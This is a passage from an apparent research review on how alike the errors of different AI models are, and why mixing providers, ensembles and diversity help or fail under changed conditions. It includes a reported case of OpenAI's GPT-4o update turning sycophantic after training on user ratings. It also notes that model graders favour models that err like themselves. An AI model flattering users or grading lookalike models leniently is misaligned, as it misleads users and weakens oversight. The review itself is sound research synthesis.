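One willing member was therefore enough when it could do the job for everyone, but didn't help when everyone had to hold back. Testing for a new fraud is more like the river game, because one insurer could do it for all of them, but that insurer might stop unless the others paid their share. The comparison used only three maps per game.

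### When the payoffs change partway through

None of these group experiments changes the rules or payoffs partway through. In *OpenSocialJax* the rules are hidden, but they stay the same for all five trials. Experiments that make such a change with groups of language models would test the theory most directly, but they appear to be very rare, if any exist.

Single models have been tested on how they adapt to change. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model designed to imitate people in psychology experiments, by having it choose repeatedly between two options. The first paid off 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 trials these rates swapped. In some runs, Centaur never switched to the option that had become better.

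A calculation shows how a learner can get stuck like this. Suppose it has chosen the first option nearly every time, has correctly estimated both success rates, and gives all past results equal weight. After the swap, its average for the first option takes about 50 more trials to fall from 80% to 50%. The average keeps falling towards 20% but does not go below it. The learner's estimate for the second option is still 20%, so it has no reason to switch.

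*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and people chose between options whose payoffs changed over time. The models explored less effectively than people, and they fell behind much faster without extended reasoning. With it, they came close to human performance in some conditions. Current models are more capable, so these results may overstate how slowly they would adapt.

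*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) includes a card-sorting task in which players have to work out a rule that later changes without warning. The model's errors came more often from following the old rule than from other causes. This is weak evidence that the model adapts slowly, because even a perfect player would apply the old rule at least once after the change.

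Single-model tests cannot show how a group would respond. Forty copies might all get stuck, or the few that happened to try the other option might alert the rest. He and colleagues' map game could test this with small changes. After the players had converged, the experimenters would add a higher peak elsewhere and leave the old one in place, so that nobody's payoff fell. They would compare copies of one model with a mixture of equally capable models, and they would also compare contact every round with contact every fifth round. The score would be the average payoff over several such changes. In a further condition, one player would drill at random every round, to test whether a single explorer helps as much as the weak links or the mixture of models.

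## Measurements of how alike different models' errors are

Measurements on hundreds of models suggest that changing provider makes errors less alike, but usually not by much. This matters because mixing models from different companies is the obvious remedy for monoculture. Forty insurers that spread their business over five providers would get five independent chances of spotting a new fraud only if the five companies' models made different mistakes.

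### Agreement when both models are wrong

Two good models will both choose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question most of the time, so a high rate of agreement may show only that both are good. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. If a question has four options and each model picked one of the three wrong answers at random, the two would match a third of the time.

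The comparison covered 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 on a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if models picked wrong answers at random.

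Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 75% of the wrong answers to each question and the other two attract 12.5% each. When two unrelated models are both wrong, they would then choose the same option 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time, almost exactly the HELM average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong. That frequency matters more to an insurer that can only pay a claim or investigate it, because each claim then has only one wrong answer and two models that are both wrong always agree.

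### How much the provider matters

Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with more matching errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture about 8. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2 points, while accuracy had a much larger effect. The errors of two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 points more often than those of two average models. An insurer that bought two of the best models from rival companies could therefore expect their errors to be more alike than those of two average models from the same company, although it would also get fewer errors.

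Models from different companies can also make very similar errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models, but a customer who bought both for variety would have gotten little variety in their errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that keeps all the questions and subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

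κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. With four options and two models that are each right 80% of the time, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65%. If the models actually choose the same option on 80% of questions, κ (kappa) is about 0.42. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. (The full version also uses the probabilities that models give to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.)

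Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. This similarity makes it risky to use one company's model to check another's. When Goel and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

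Both studies used models that are now old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. These two papers found lower correlations between models from different families.

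| Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors on easier questions (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Correlation of errors on harder questions (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Correlation of errors on false claims (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims that both models accepted (Gorbett and colleagues) | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Two models with Chen's average correlation on easier questions count as about 1.31 independent models if they come from the same family and about 1.37 if they come from different families, according to the formula for the effective number of learners.

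The last two rows of the table show that a clear drop in correlation can have little effect on how often both models fail. With a second type of classifier, pairs from different families even accepted slightly more false claims together than pairs from the same family. If p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and r is the correlation between their errors, both fail on a share

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

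of cases. Suppose an insurer has two models from one family that each miss 10% of forged claims, with a correlation of 0.36. Both miss about 4.2% of the forgeries. Replacing one of them with an equally good model from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, reduces this to 3.3%. But if the replacement misses 15% of forgeries, the figure is back to 4.3%. The second provider's accuracy can matter as much as its independence.

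Other comparisons found even smaller differences. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and the errors of models from the same family were not detectably more alike than those of models from different families. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that unusually diverse sets of models gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than equally capable sets, but the difference could be due to chance.

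### When every model fails

Pairwise correlations can understate how often a whole group fails together, as the example of leaves with a shared blind spot showed. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. With just 17 such problems, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%, but even the low end is above the prediction. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar excess in a panel of nine models, which were all wrong on 5.1% of items.

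Multiple-choice tests can hide questions that every model would otherwise get wrong. A model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so in a large group at least one model nearly always picks the correct answer. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without listing the options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them.

Even when one model is right, comparing the models' answers may not show which one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote did worse because the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Agents in the weak-links model avoid this problem because they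 see each other's payoffs, but forty insurers that only compared their models' fraud scores would still face it.

Job applicants face a similar problem when every employer's model rejects them. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all 20 used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If their rankings were random, only 0.3% would miss out. When the firms used different language models, about 20% did. Different models removed most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but left far more than independent rankings would have. (Some of those applicants may simply have been unsuitable.)

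In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt looked for this problem and its opposite, multiplicity, in which equally accurate models treat the same person differently for no good reason. Across six prediction tasks, they found some support for both worries. Their 50 models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Arbitrary differences are unfair to applicants, but they might help a group adapt by keeping different actions in use.

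### What counts as a coincidence

Measured correlations depend on whether the analyst allows for the difficulty of the questions. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards from Kim and colleagues' study using a method from educational testing. It estimates the probability that a model gets a question right as

Φ(aθ + d).

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how well the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ (phi) turns the result into a probability. Models count as alike only if they still make the same errors after allowing for θ, d and a. Under this baseline, most of the apparent correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

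However, the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model makes the same errors on forged photographs, the method will classify those photographs as difficult and attribute the shared errors to difficulty instead of correlation between the models. This may be why OpenAI's models seemed hardly correlated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone. Forty random forests, which are simple programs that combine many decision trees, also seemed hardly correlated until the comparison included other kinds of program.

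The HELM models may therefore be nearly independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they may all be so similar that the method cannot detect their similarity. The Hugging Face data are clearer. Those models formed two clusters that tended to match who had developed them, and matched neither their overall accuracy nor their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that this leaderboard contains some monoculture. They recommend choosing baselines on theoretical grounds, trying several, and explaining any differences in the results.

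The format of a test can also make models' errors more alike for reasons unrelated to what the models know. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest shared pattern among 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. A single small model accounted for much of this pattern. Two models that both favour "C" when they don't know the answer would match on many wrong answers without sharing any false belief.

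### Forecasts of real events

Benchmarks with fixed answers cannot measure how quickly models adapt to a shift. Forecasting questions better resemble a changing world because models must predict events whose outcomes may not be in their training data.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro gave 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model's error on each question was its probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Across pairs of models, the errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect a single oracle with some noise.

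That number should also be compared with a baseline. Suppose two forecasters predict coin tosses, and their probabilities vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86, because both are measured against the same outcomes. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research rather than from these 568 questions.

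The direction of the errors is better evidence of shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The human forecasters on Metaculus were also much more accurate, so the questions were not simply unpredictable. However, the forecasters could follow the news while a question was open, while the models saw only its text and background.

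The study is also a weak test of how models handle change, because it tested models available in 2025 on questions resolved as early as 2019. Some models had probably seen the outcomes during training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely affected, but removing them left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.78.

Spiro then examined whether the models' errors had spread to human forecasts, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards what eventually happened. After allowing for that, Spiro found no reliable sign of influence from the models. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one estimated, so it cannot rule out a modest influence. The forecasters were also Metaculus users, who are unusually skilled and may rely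 on AI less than other people do.

The influence may instead have run from people to models. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters tended to overestimate in the same subject areas as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. The result is tentative because it covers only five subject areas. If Spiro is right, human investigators are a less independent check on a model than they appear, because the model may have learned from the same past cases as they did.

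*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test. Its 113 Metaculus questions all resolved after the models' training data ended, and each model received relevant news from before the outcome. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5, from three different companies, made very similar forecasts. Grok 4 and a version of gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions made forecasts that differed more from theirs.

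The researchers then looked for the best team of five forecasts, allowing up to three from the same model. Scores ran from 0 for always answering 50% to 100 for perfect foresight. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points, even though it was only the third most accurate model on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because other models could replace them. Buying from two companies can therefore improve forecasts a lot or hardly at all, depending on which two. The exact gains are uncertain because Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the best team on the same 113 questions.

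Older kinds of forecasting software, like language models, make correlated errors. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), a study of epidemic forecasts, the models fell into a few clusters, with error correlations often above 0.95 within a cluster. Averaging the forecasts improved accuracy by 34%, whereas it would have improved accuracy by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors independent.

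### Do errors become more alike on unfamiliar inputs?

A new kind of fraud is unfamiliar to every model, so similarity on standard exam questions may be a poor guide to how alike models' errors on it would be. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer for organisations that use AI agents, warns that a novel situation can make all the agents fail at once. It supports its general case with Kim and colleagues' 60% figure, but that figure comes from ordinary exam questions and doesn't measure errors in novel situations.

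Some studies of obscure or invented subjects do find shared errors. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), language models wrote multiple-choice questions about concepts that don't exist, and 13 models from four families answered them. On one type of question, the models chose the intended answer 54% of the time, well above chance. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered questions about 300 writing systems, many of them obscure, and their errors were skewed in nearly the same directions by nearly the same amounts.

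*From Outliers to Errors* (2026) found less overlap between models' errors in translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. It identified 150 passages in which at least one of four models had made a major error, and none in which all four had. But the reviewers checked only translations that differed unusually strongly from reference versions, so they may have missed some shared errors. *SWORD* (2026) also found that Llama 3.1 agreed unusually little with the other models when judging distorted facts in languages other than English.

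The form of the answer may explain part of this conflict. A translation can be wrong in many ways, but a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so two models that both get it wrong are more likely to give the same answer. Fraud screening is closer to the multiple-choice test, because two models that misread a photograph for different reasons will still both approve the claim.

Difficulty is easier to measure than unfamiliarity, but the results are also mixed. Goel and colleagues found that errors were only slightly more alike on harder questions. In Chen's 15-model comparison, the average correlation was lower on the harder test (0.38, compared with 0.46), but all 15 models failed together about as often on both tests (3.0% and 3.3%).

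### Stock picks after the market fell

A better test would follow the same models before and after conditions changed. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) did something similar, comparing calm periods with periods when the Nasdaq-100 index had fallen over roughly the previous month. It used daily calls to buy or sell 24 large US stocks, made by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. The first two rows of this table cover only cases in which all three models made a call on the same stock.

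| | Calm market | After a fall |
|---|---|---|
| All three models said Buy | 97.0% | 95.6% |
| Average correlation of errors | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Buys as a share of Claude's calls | 100% | 98% |
| Buys as a share of Gemini's calls | 97% | 88% |
| Buys as a share of DeepSeek's calls | 82% | 68% |

The correlation of errors hardly changed when the market fell. This follows almost automatically from the first row, because models that make the same recommendation on the same stock are all right or all wrong. The sample also excludes any case in which a model recommended Hold. If a model switched from Buy to Hold, those cases would drop out of the comparison, which could make the three models look more alike than they were.

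After a fall, the stocks rose over the following month 62% of the time, compared with 53% in calm periods, so it was not clearly a mistake to keep buying. A fall in the market therefore counts as a shift only if selling has become the better action.

DeepSeek's calls changed the most, so it would be the natural candidate for a model that learns independently of the others. Zhang tested its Sell calls in a trading policy that sold stocks based on them. The stocks sold later fell 58.5% of the time, compared with 51.4% for stocks picked at random on the same dates, a difference that could easily be chance. DeepSeek was less like the other two models, but there was no clear evidence that its Sell calls contained useful information that theirs lacked.

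## Experiments that build differences into a set of models

DeepSeek and Claude differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of variety. Some researchers have instead deliberately built varied sets of models or machines and compared them with more uniform sets. In several of these experiments, variety reduced the damage from a change but worsened performance while conditions stayed the same.

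### Models that train on each other's output

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested the effect of variety among models in a retraining loop. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations of that text, and trained it on those continuations in the next round. A lone model in such a loop gradually loses rarer knowledge and accumulates errors. Hodel and West compared lone models with groups of 2, 4 and 16 over ten rounds.

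Every group had the same total amount of text. In the first round, a lone model trained on all of it, while each model in a group of 16 trained on its own sixteenth. After each round, Hodel and West pooled all the text the group had generated, shuffled it and divided it equally again. They scored each model on how well it predicted real Wikipedia text that none of the models had trained on, and averaged the scores within each group.

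Lone models did best at first, but they and the groups of two then got worse quickly. The groups of 16 started badly and slowly improved. Groups of four had the best average over the ten rounds, and by the end their performance was roughly stable.

Each added model leaves less text for the others. With 16 models, each gets only about 6% of the text in the first round, which explains why they start poorly and benefit only later. Hodel and West suggest that a model gains little from text it wrote itself, because that text mostly repeats what the model already represents, including its errors. Text from a model that started with different articles is more likely to contain something new. In support of this, they found that a lone model given less text deteriorated about as much as one given all of it, so the smaller shares alone do not explain the later benefit.

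The best number of models depended on the number of rounds and the size of the model. Single models did best over the first two or three rounds, while over 20 rounds the best number was higher than four. With a model almost three times as large, groups of 16 did best over ten rounds. The groups' early disadvantage disappeared when Hodel and West paired two different base models that both trained on all the text, or gave a second model new text instead of half of the first model's text.

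Like the theory of local aggregators, this result favours models that learn from different communities. But the test text never changed, so the experiment measured how well a group keeps old knowledge, not how quickly it learns something new. Every model also trained on a random share of the whole group's output after the first round, so the experiment did not test slow contact between communities.

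### Machines with varied bodies

Hein and Bongard (2026), in *Environmental resilience via morphological diversity within machines*, tested simulated machines in new conditions. They evolved 100 small machines made of springs, each with its own shape and way of moving, and trained them all to travel to the right on flat ground. They then trained connectors, each made of five springs and controlled by a small neural network, to hold two machines together and keep the pair moving. They trained some connectors only on pairs of identical machines and others on pairs of different ones. The connectors had either soft springs, which held the machines loosely, or stiff springs, which held them tightly.

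Hein and Bongard put the pairs into 12 new environments, including ice, sand, wind and steps, and allowed no further learning. Single machines had travelled almost four body lengths on flat ground but only slightly more than two in the new environments. Pairs of different machines travelled furthest on average if they had loose connectors that had also been trained on different machines. Pairs with tight connectors did poorly. The advantage of variety grew when Hein and Bongard chained together five, ten or 20 machines.

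They also trained specialist connectors in each new environment and took the best of ten. In some environments, the varied pairs beat these specialists even though their connectors had been trained only on flat ground. In the others, the specialists did at least as well.

Different machines disturb each other in more ways during training, so their connector is exposed to a wider range of situations. In the wind, about 12% of the network states in connectors trained on different machines had never occurred during training, compared with 27% in connectors trained on identical machines. The share was lower for connectors trained on different machines in nine of the 12 environments, all except sand, sticky ground and the treadmill.

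These loose connectors are not weak links in the economic sense, because they act all the time and no machine discovers anything for the others to copy. The improvement was in the part that combines the machines. For an insurer, the nearest equivalent would be software that combines several models' fraud scores. By analogy, that software might cope better with a new type of fraud if it had learned to combine models that often disagree.

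### Ensembles before and after a shift

Minku, White and Yao studied a similar question in *The Impact of Diversity on On-line Ensemble Learning*. They trained ensembles of 25 decision trees on a stream of examples and changed the correct rule partway through. Each tree trained on each example a random number of times, with an average of λ. When λ is 1, the trees learn from much the same examples and become alike. Lowering λ makes the trees differ more because each one learns from fewer examples.

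Before the change, ensembles of similar trees made fewer errors. Shortly after it, varied ensembles did better, especially if the change was severe. Later, variety mattered less, and it did not speed up recovery. Variety therefore reduces total errors only if changes come often enough for the errors avoided shortly after each one to outnumber the extra errors made in between.

Some of the benefit may instead come from each tree having less of the old rule to unlearn, because with λ at 0.01 the average tree trains on only about ten of the first 1,000 examples. In *DDD*, Minku and Yao later maintained ensembles with different levels of variety so that they didn't have to choose a single level, and reported better accuracy than with other methods.

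Tests with neural networks usually alter the inputs, for example by blurring images, and allow no relearning. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) compares several kinds of ensemble on increasingly corrupted images. A deep ensemble, which combines independently trained networks, did slightly better than LoRA ensembles, whose members share a base model and differ only in a small set of added weights. Both kinds got much worse as the corruption increased. From the mildest level to the most severe, the deep ensemble's accuracy fell from 73% to 36%. Its Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, rose from 0.38 to 0.76, while that of the LoRA ensembles rose from 0.40 to 0.80.

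### Seeds, data and separate pretraining

*Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2020) compared several sources of variety in ensembles of image classifiers, using 19 tasks with only 1,000 training examples each.

| How the members differed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A single model, for comparison | 70.6% |
| Fine-tuning seed only | 74.9% |
| Fine-tuning settings | 75.6% |
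| Pretraining data | 76.4% |
| Pretraining seed | 76.5% |
| Pretraining data and seed | 76.8% |

Most of the gain came from fine-tuning one base model in different ways, which takes little compute. Separate pretraining added another 1.2 points. Its advantage was 2.2 points on altered versions of ImageNet, a standard image collection, so separate pretraining may matter more when the data change, although the two results come from different tasks.

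Pretraining on different data did no better than pretraining with different seeds. Newer work on language models also finds that a separate pretraining run matters more than separate data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) report that the correlation between models' safety failures was 0.984 if they shared a pretraining run, 0.811 if they shared only the pretraining data, and 0.779 if they shared neither.

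Resampling the training data makes models differ even less than changing the seed does. On one standard image dataset in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), resampling created only 11% as much disagreement. Neither method adds missing evidence, so the lower bound on extra data still applies.

To explain why variants of one language model stay alike, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, divide the avoidable error of an average ensemble member into two parts:

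avoidable error = error that pooling removes + error that remains in the pool.

The first part measures how much the members disagree. The second includes the errors they all share, which cannot be detected by comparing members. Disagreement falls predictably as members share more of their training before they separate. LoRA variants share all of their pretraining, so they disagree little.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that disagreement shrinks as models grow. Their estimates imply that it falls by 17% to 37% when models become ten times larger, depending on the model family. The rest of the error shrinks faster, so pooling removes a growing share of the total error. As size increases, several models therefore become more competitive with a single model that has the same total number of parameters.

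Separate pretraining can also produce differences that ordinary tests miss. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 tiny models on statements about cities, such as the distance between two of them, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, with each example using cities only in the Americas or only elsewhere. On new questions with the same restriction, the median model was right 89% of the time. On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference.

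If forty insurers each used a model from a separate run, and good runs were as rare as these 15 in 278, the chance that at least one insurer had a good model would be about 89%. If all forty fine-tuned the same run, the chance would be about 5%. The insurers would still need checked cases of the new fraud to tell which model was good, because neither pretraining performance nor accuracy on familiar questions reliably identified the good runs in Yang and Park's experiment.

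### Which differences are worth paying for

No experiment compares every way of making deployments differ on the same task, so a ranking has to combine results from different tasks.

The easiest change is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) finds that a higher temperature changes individual answers but rarely the majority answer. Too much randomness also lowers accuracy. In the mathematics competition covered by *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored about 39 at temperature 1.0 and 37 at 1.2.

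The evidence on varying prompts is mixed. In the same competition, varying them lowered the score, because random sampling already made the model's wrong answers vary and some prompts were worse than the original. But *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that, for checking proofs, a set of prompts that each looked for a different kind of flaw beat twelve repeats of the best one. Varied prompts may therefore suit insurers better when several checks are useful than when one method is clearly best.

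Fine-tuning helps more when the variants learn from different data. In *ST-LoRA* (2026), an image-recognition study, ensembles were more robust to a shift in the data when each variant trained on differently altered images than when only the learning schedule varied. In *Nürnberg NLP at PsyDefDetect* (2026), a team fine-tuned one language model five times on different portions of a dataset. A majority vote among the five versions raised F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.315 to 0.373, though the team had also expanded the training data.

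Fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy. In *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026), the best fine-tuned model scored 77.3% on legal questions, while an ensemble of models from several families, without fine-tuning, scored 91.9%. The best ensemble that used one model with three prompts scored 87.2%. Some of the multi-family ensemble's advantage may come from the ability of the added models rather than their independence.

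An insurer can buy separately pretrained models from several providers instead of paying for a pretraining run, but it should compare the models' errors first. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors were more similar to those of a Gemma model, which comes from a different provider, than to those of a smaller Qwen model.

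*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* describes a way to choose models by measuring how differently they write, without knowing which answers are right. Under majority voting, sets of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable sets. But seeking variety regardless of ability can hurt performance. One selection method in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) did worse because it added weak models.

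Memory is the hardest to place in the table because these experiments did not vary it. Vaid's experiment suggested that short notes may preserve little variety. But memory, like fine-tuning on recent cases, can give a deployment information from after a shift, unlike separate pretraining on old data. The table therefore ranks the methods only by how differently they are likely to make deployments err, from most to least.

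| Way to make deployments differ | Likely effect on shared errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | Largest, even with the same data | A full training run per model, or a contract with another provider whose model may be less accurate |
| Fine-tuning on separate data | Moderate, but flaws in the base model can remain | Less data per model, or the price of collecting more |
| Fine-tuning on the same data | Small | Cheap compared with pretraining, but can reduce accuracy |
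| Different prompts | Small and dependent on the task | Little to set up, but weaker prompts reduce accuracy |
| Higher sampling temperature | Smallest, because the model keeps its blind spots | About two points in the mathematics competition when raised from 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Different memories | Not ranked | Storing and checking records; no measured effect on accuracy |

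## Cases in which many users relied on one system

Most well-known failures of shared systems begin with a sudden fault, such as a bad software update, while the world stays the same. They are evidence that users of one system fail together, but not that those users are slow to notice when conditions change. The records are good enough to tell these two problems apart in three cases: a crop disease in 1970, a wave of losses among investment funds in 2007, and a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

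### One weakness in most of the corn

In 1970, an estimated 85 to 90% of the corn grown in the United States had Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, an inherited trait that stops a plant from producing fertile pollen. Bauer explains in *The Corn Blight Problem* that seed companies had used it since the early 1960s because it saved them the cost of removing tassels by hand. Then a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight adapted to this cytoplasm. Together with drought in some areas, the disease cut that year's production by about 700 million bushels, or 15% of the forecast. This was a real shift in conditions, because the seed had been a good choice for years before the fungus changed.

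Farmers could not easily see how genetically similar their crops were. *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* recounts a 1979 argument by Mooney, a critic of the seed industry, that the many brand names had disguised the corn's uniformity. Similarly, two insurers could buy fraud-detection software from different companies without realizing that both products are built on the same base model.

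*Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) reports that the new form of the fungus was discovered in the Philippines in 1961 and first appeared in the Corn Belt, the main growing region, in 1969. It damaged scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa that year, but farmers still planted mostly susceptible corn the next spring. Some of this delay was unavoidable, because companies grow seed a year before farmers plant it. It is less clear whether the companies could have acted on the discovery in the Philippines. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* argues that the epidemic was unusually bad luck rather than a grievous error by the industry.

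The corn crop's uniformity probably made the diagnosis easier, because one weakness explained most of the damage. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* reports that three University of Illinois researchers, Art Hooker, Dave Smith and Sung Lim, traced the damage to the shared cytoplasm. According to the plant pathologist Jerald Pataky, experiments had identified the cause and a potential solution by late summer 1970. That solution was in place two years later, after one cycle of seed production.

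The resistant seed had normal cytoplasm, which the Texas type had largely replaced. The corn that still had it preserved an older option that was now the better one again, like an out-of-date leaf node in a star network.

Resistant seed spread unevenly in 1971. Farmers planted more of it in the areas that the blight had hit hardest, and more susceptible seed in areas that had escaped. About 55% of the Corn Belt's acreage had slight or mild infection that season, yet yields were the highest on record. Bauer says the disease was mild mainly because the weather was cool and dry, so luck, as well as good research, did a lot to keep the epidemic short.

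South Africa's breeding programmes withdrew the Texas cytoplasm only after an outbreak there in 1974, as *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal pathogens* notes. Its breeders had probably heard of the American epidemic by then. If so, the warning reached them through a weak link, but they did not act on it until the disease had caused damage in South Africa.

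### Funds that sold at the same time

A group can also fail together because its members react quickly. Quantitative long/short funds use statistical models to choose which shares to own and which to bet against. In the week of 6 August 2007, some of these funds suffered unprecedented losses. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that at least one large fund had to sell its portfolio quickly, possibly because a lender demanded cash. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar portfolios and put them under pressure too.

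These funds shared a way of choosing investments rather than a single product, and the change came from inside the group. In a later version of the study, Khandani and Lo (2011) used simulations that suggested a burst of selling between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, five days before the main one. A fund that lost money that morning could not tell from its own results that a similar fund was selling. Their explanation is still partly conjecture, because they had to reconstruct events from simulated portfolios and transaction data.

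The weak-links model leaves out the danger in this episode, which was that each fund's selling lowered the price the others could get. In the model, an action's payoff stays the same however many agents switch to it. If ten similar funds each push prices down by 1% when they sell, the first sells at nearly the old price and the last loses about 10%. Faster communication might only have made the funds sell closer together in time. No supplier could tell them to take turns. Khandani and Lo find evidence that the unwinding continued until the end of the year.

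### An update that flattered its users

In the spring of 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default personality could not suit them all. On 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

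OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training, where the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this reward weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI decided to launch the model even though some of its expert testers had felt that it was slightly off. None of the pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, the general results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it.

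That trial resembled the setup recommended in the weak-links theory, where a small community tries a different action before everyone else. Such a community is useful only if somebody measures the outcome that matters. OpenAI judged the trial partly by user ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem, so the trial gave no warning of it.

The launch brought widespread reports of excessive flattery. OpenAI watched early usage for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days from the start of the rollout.

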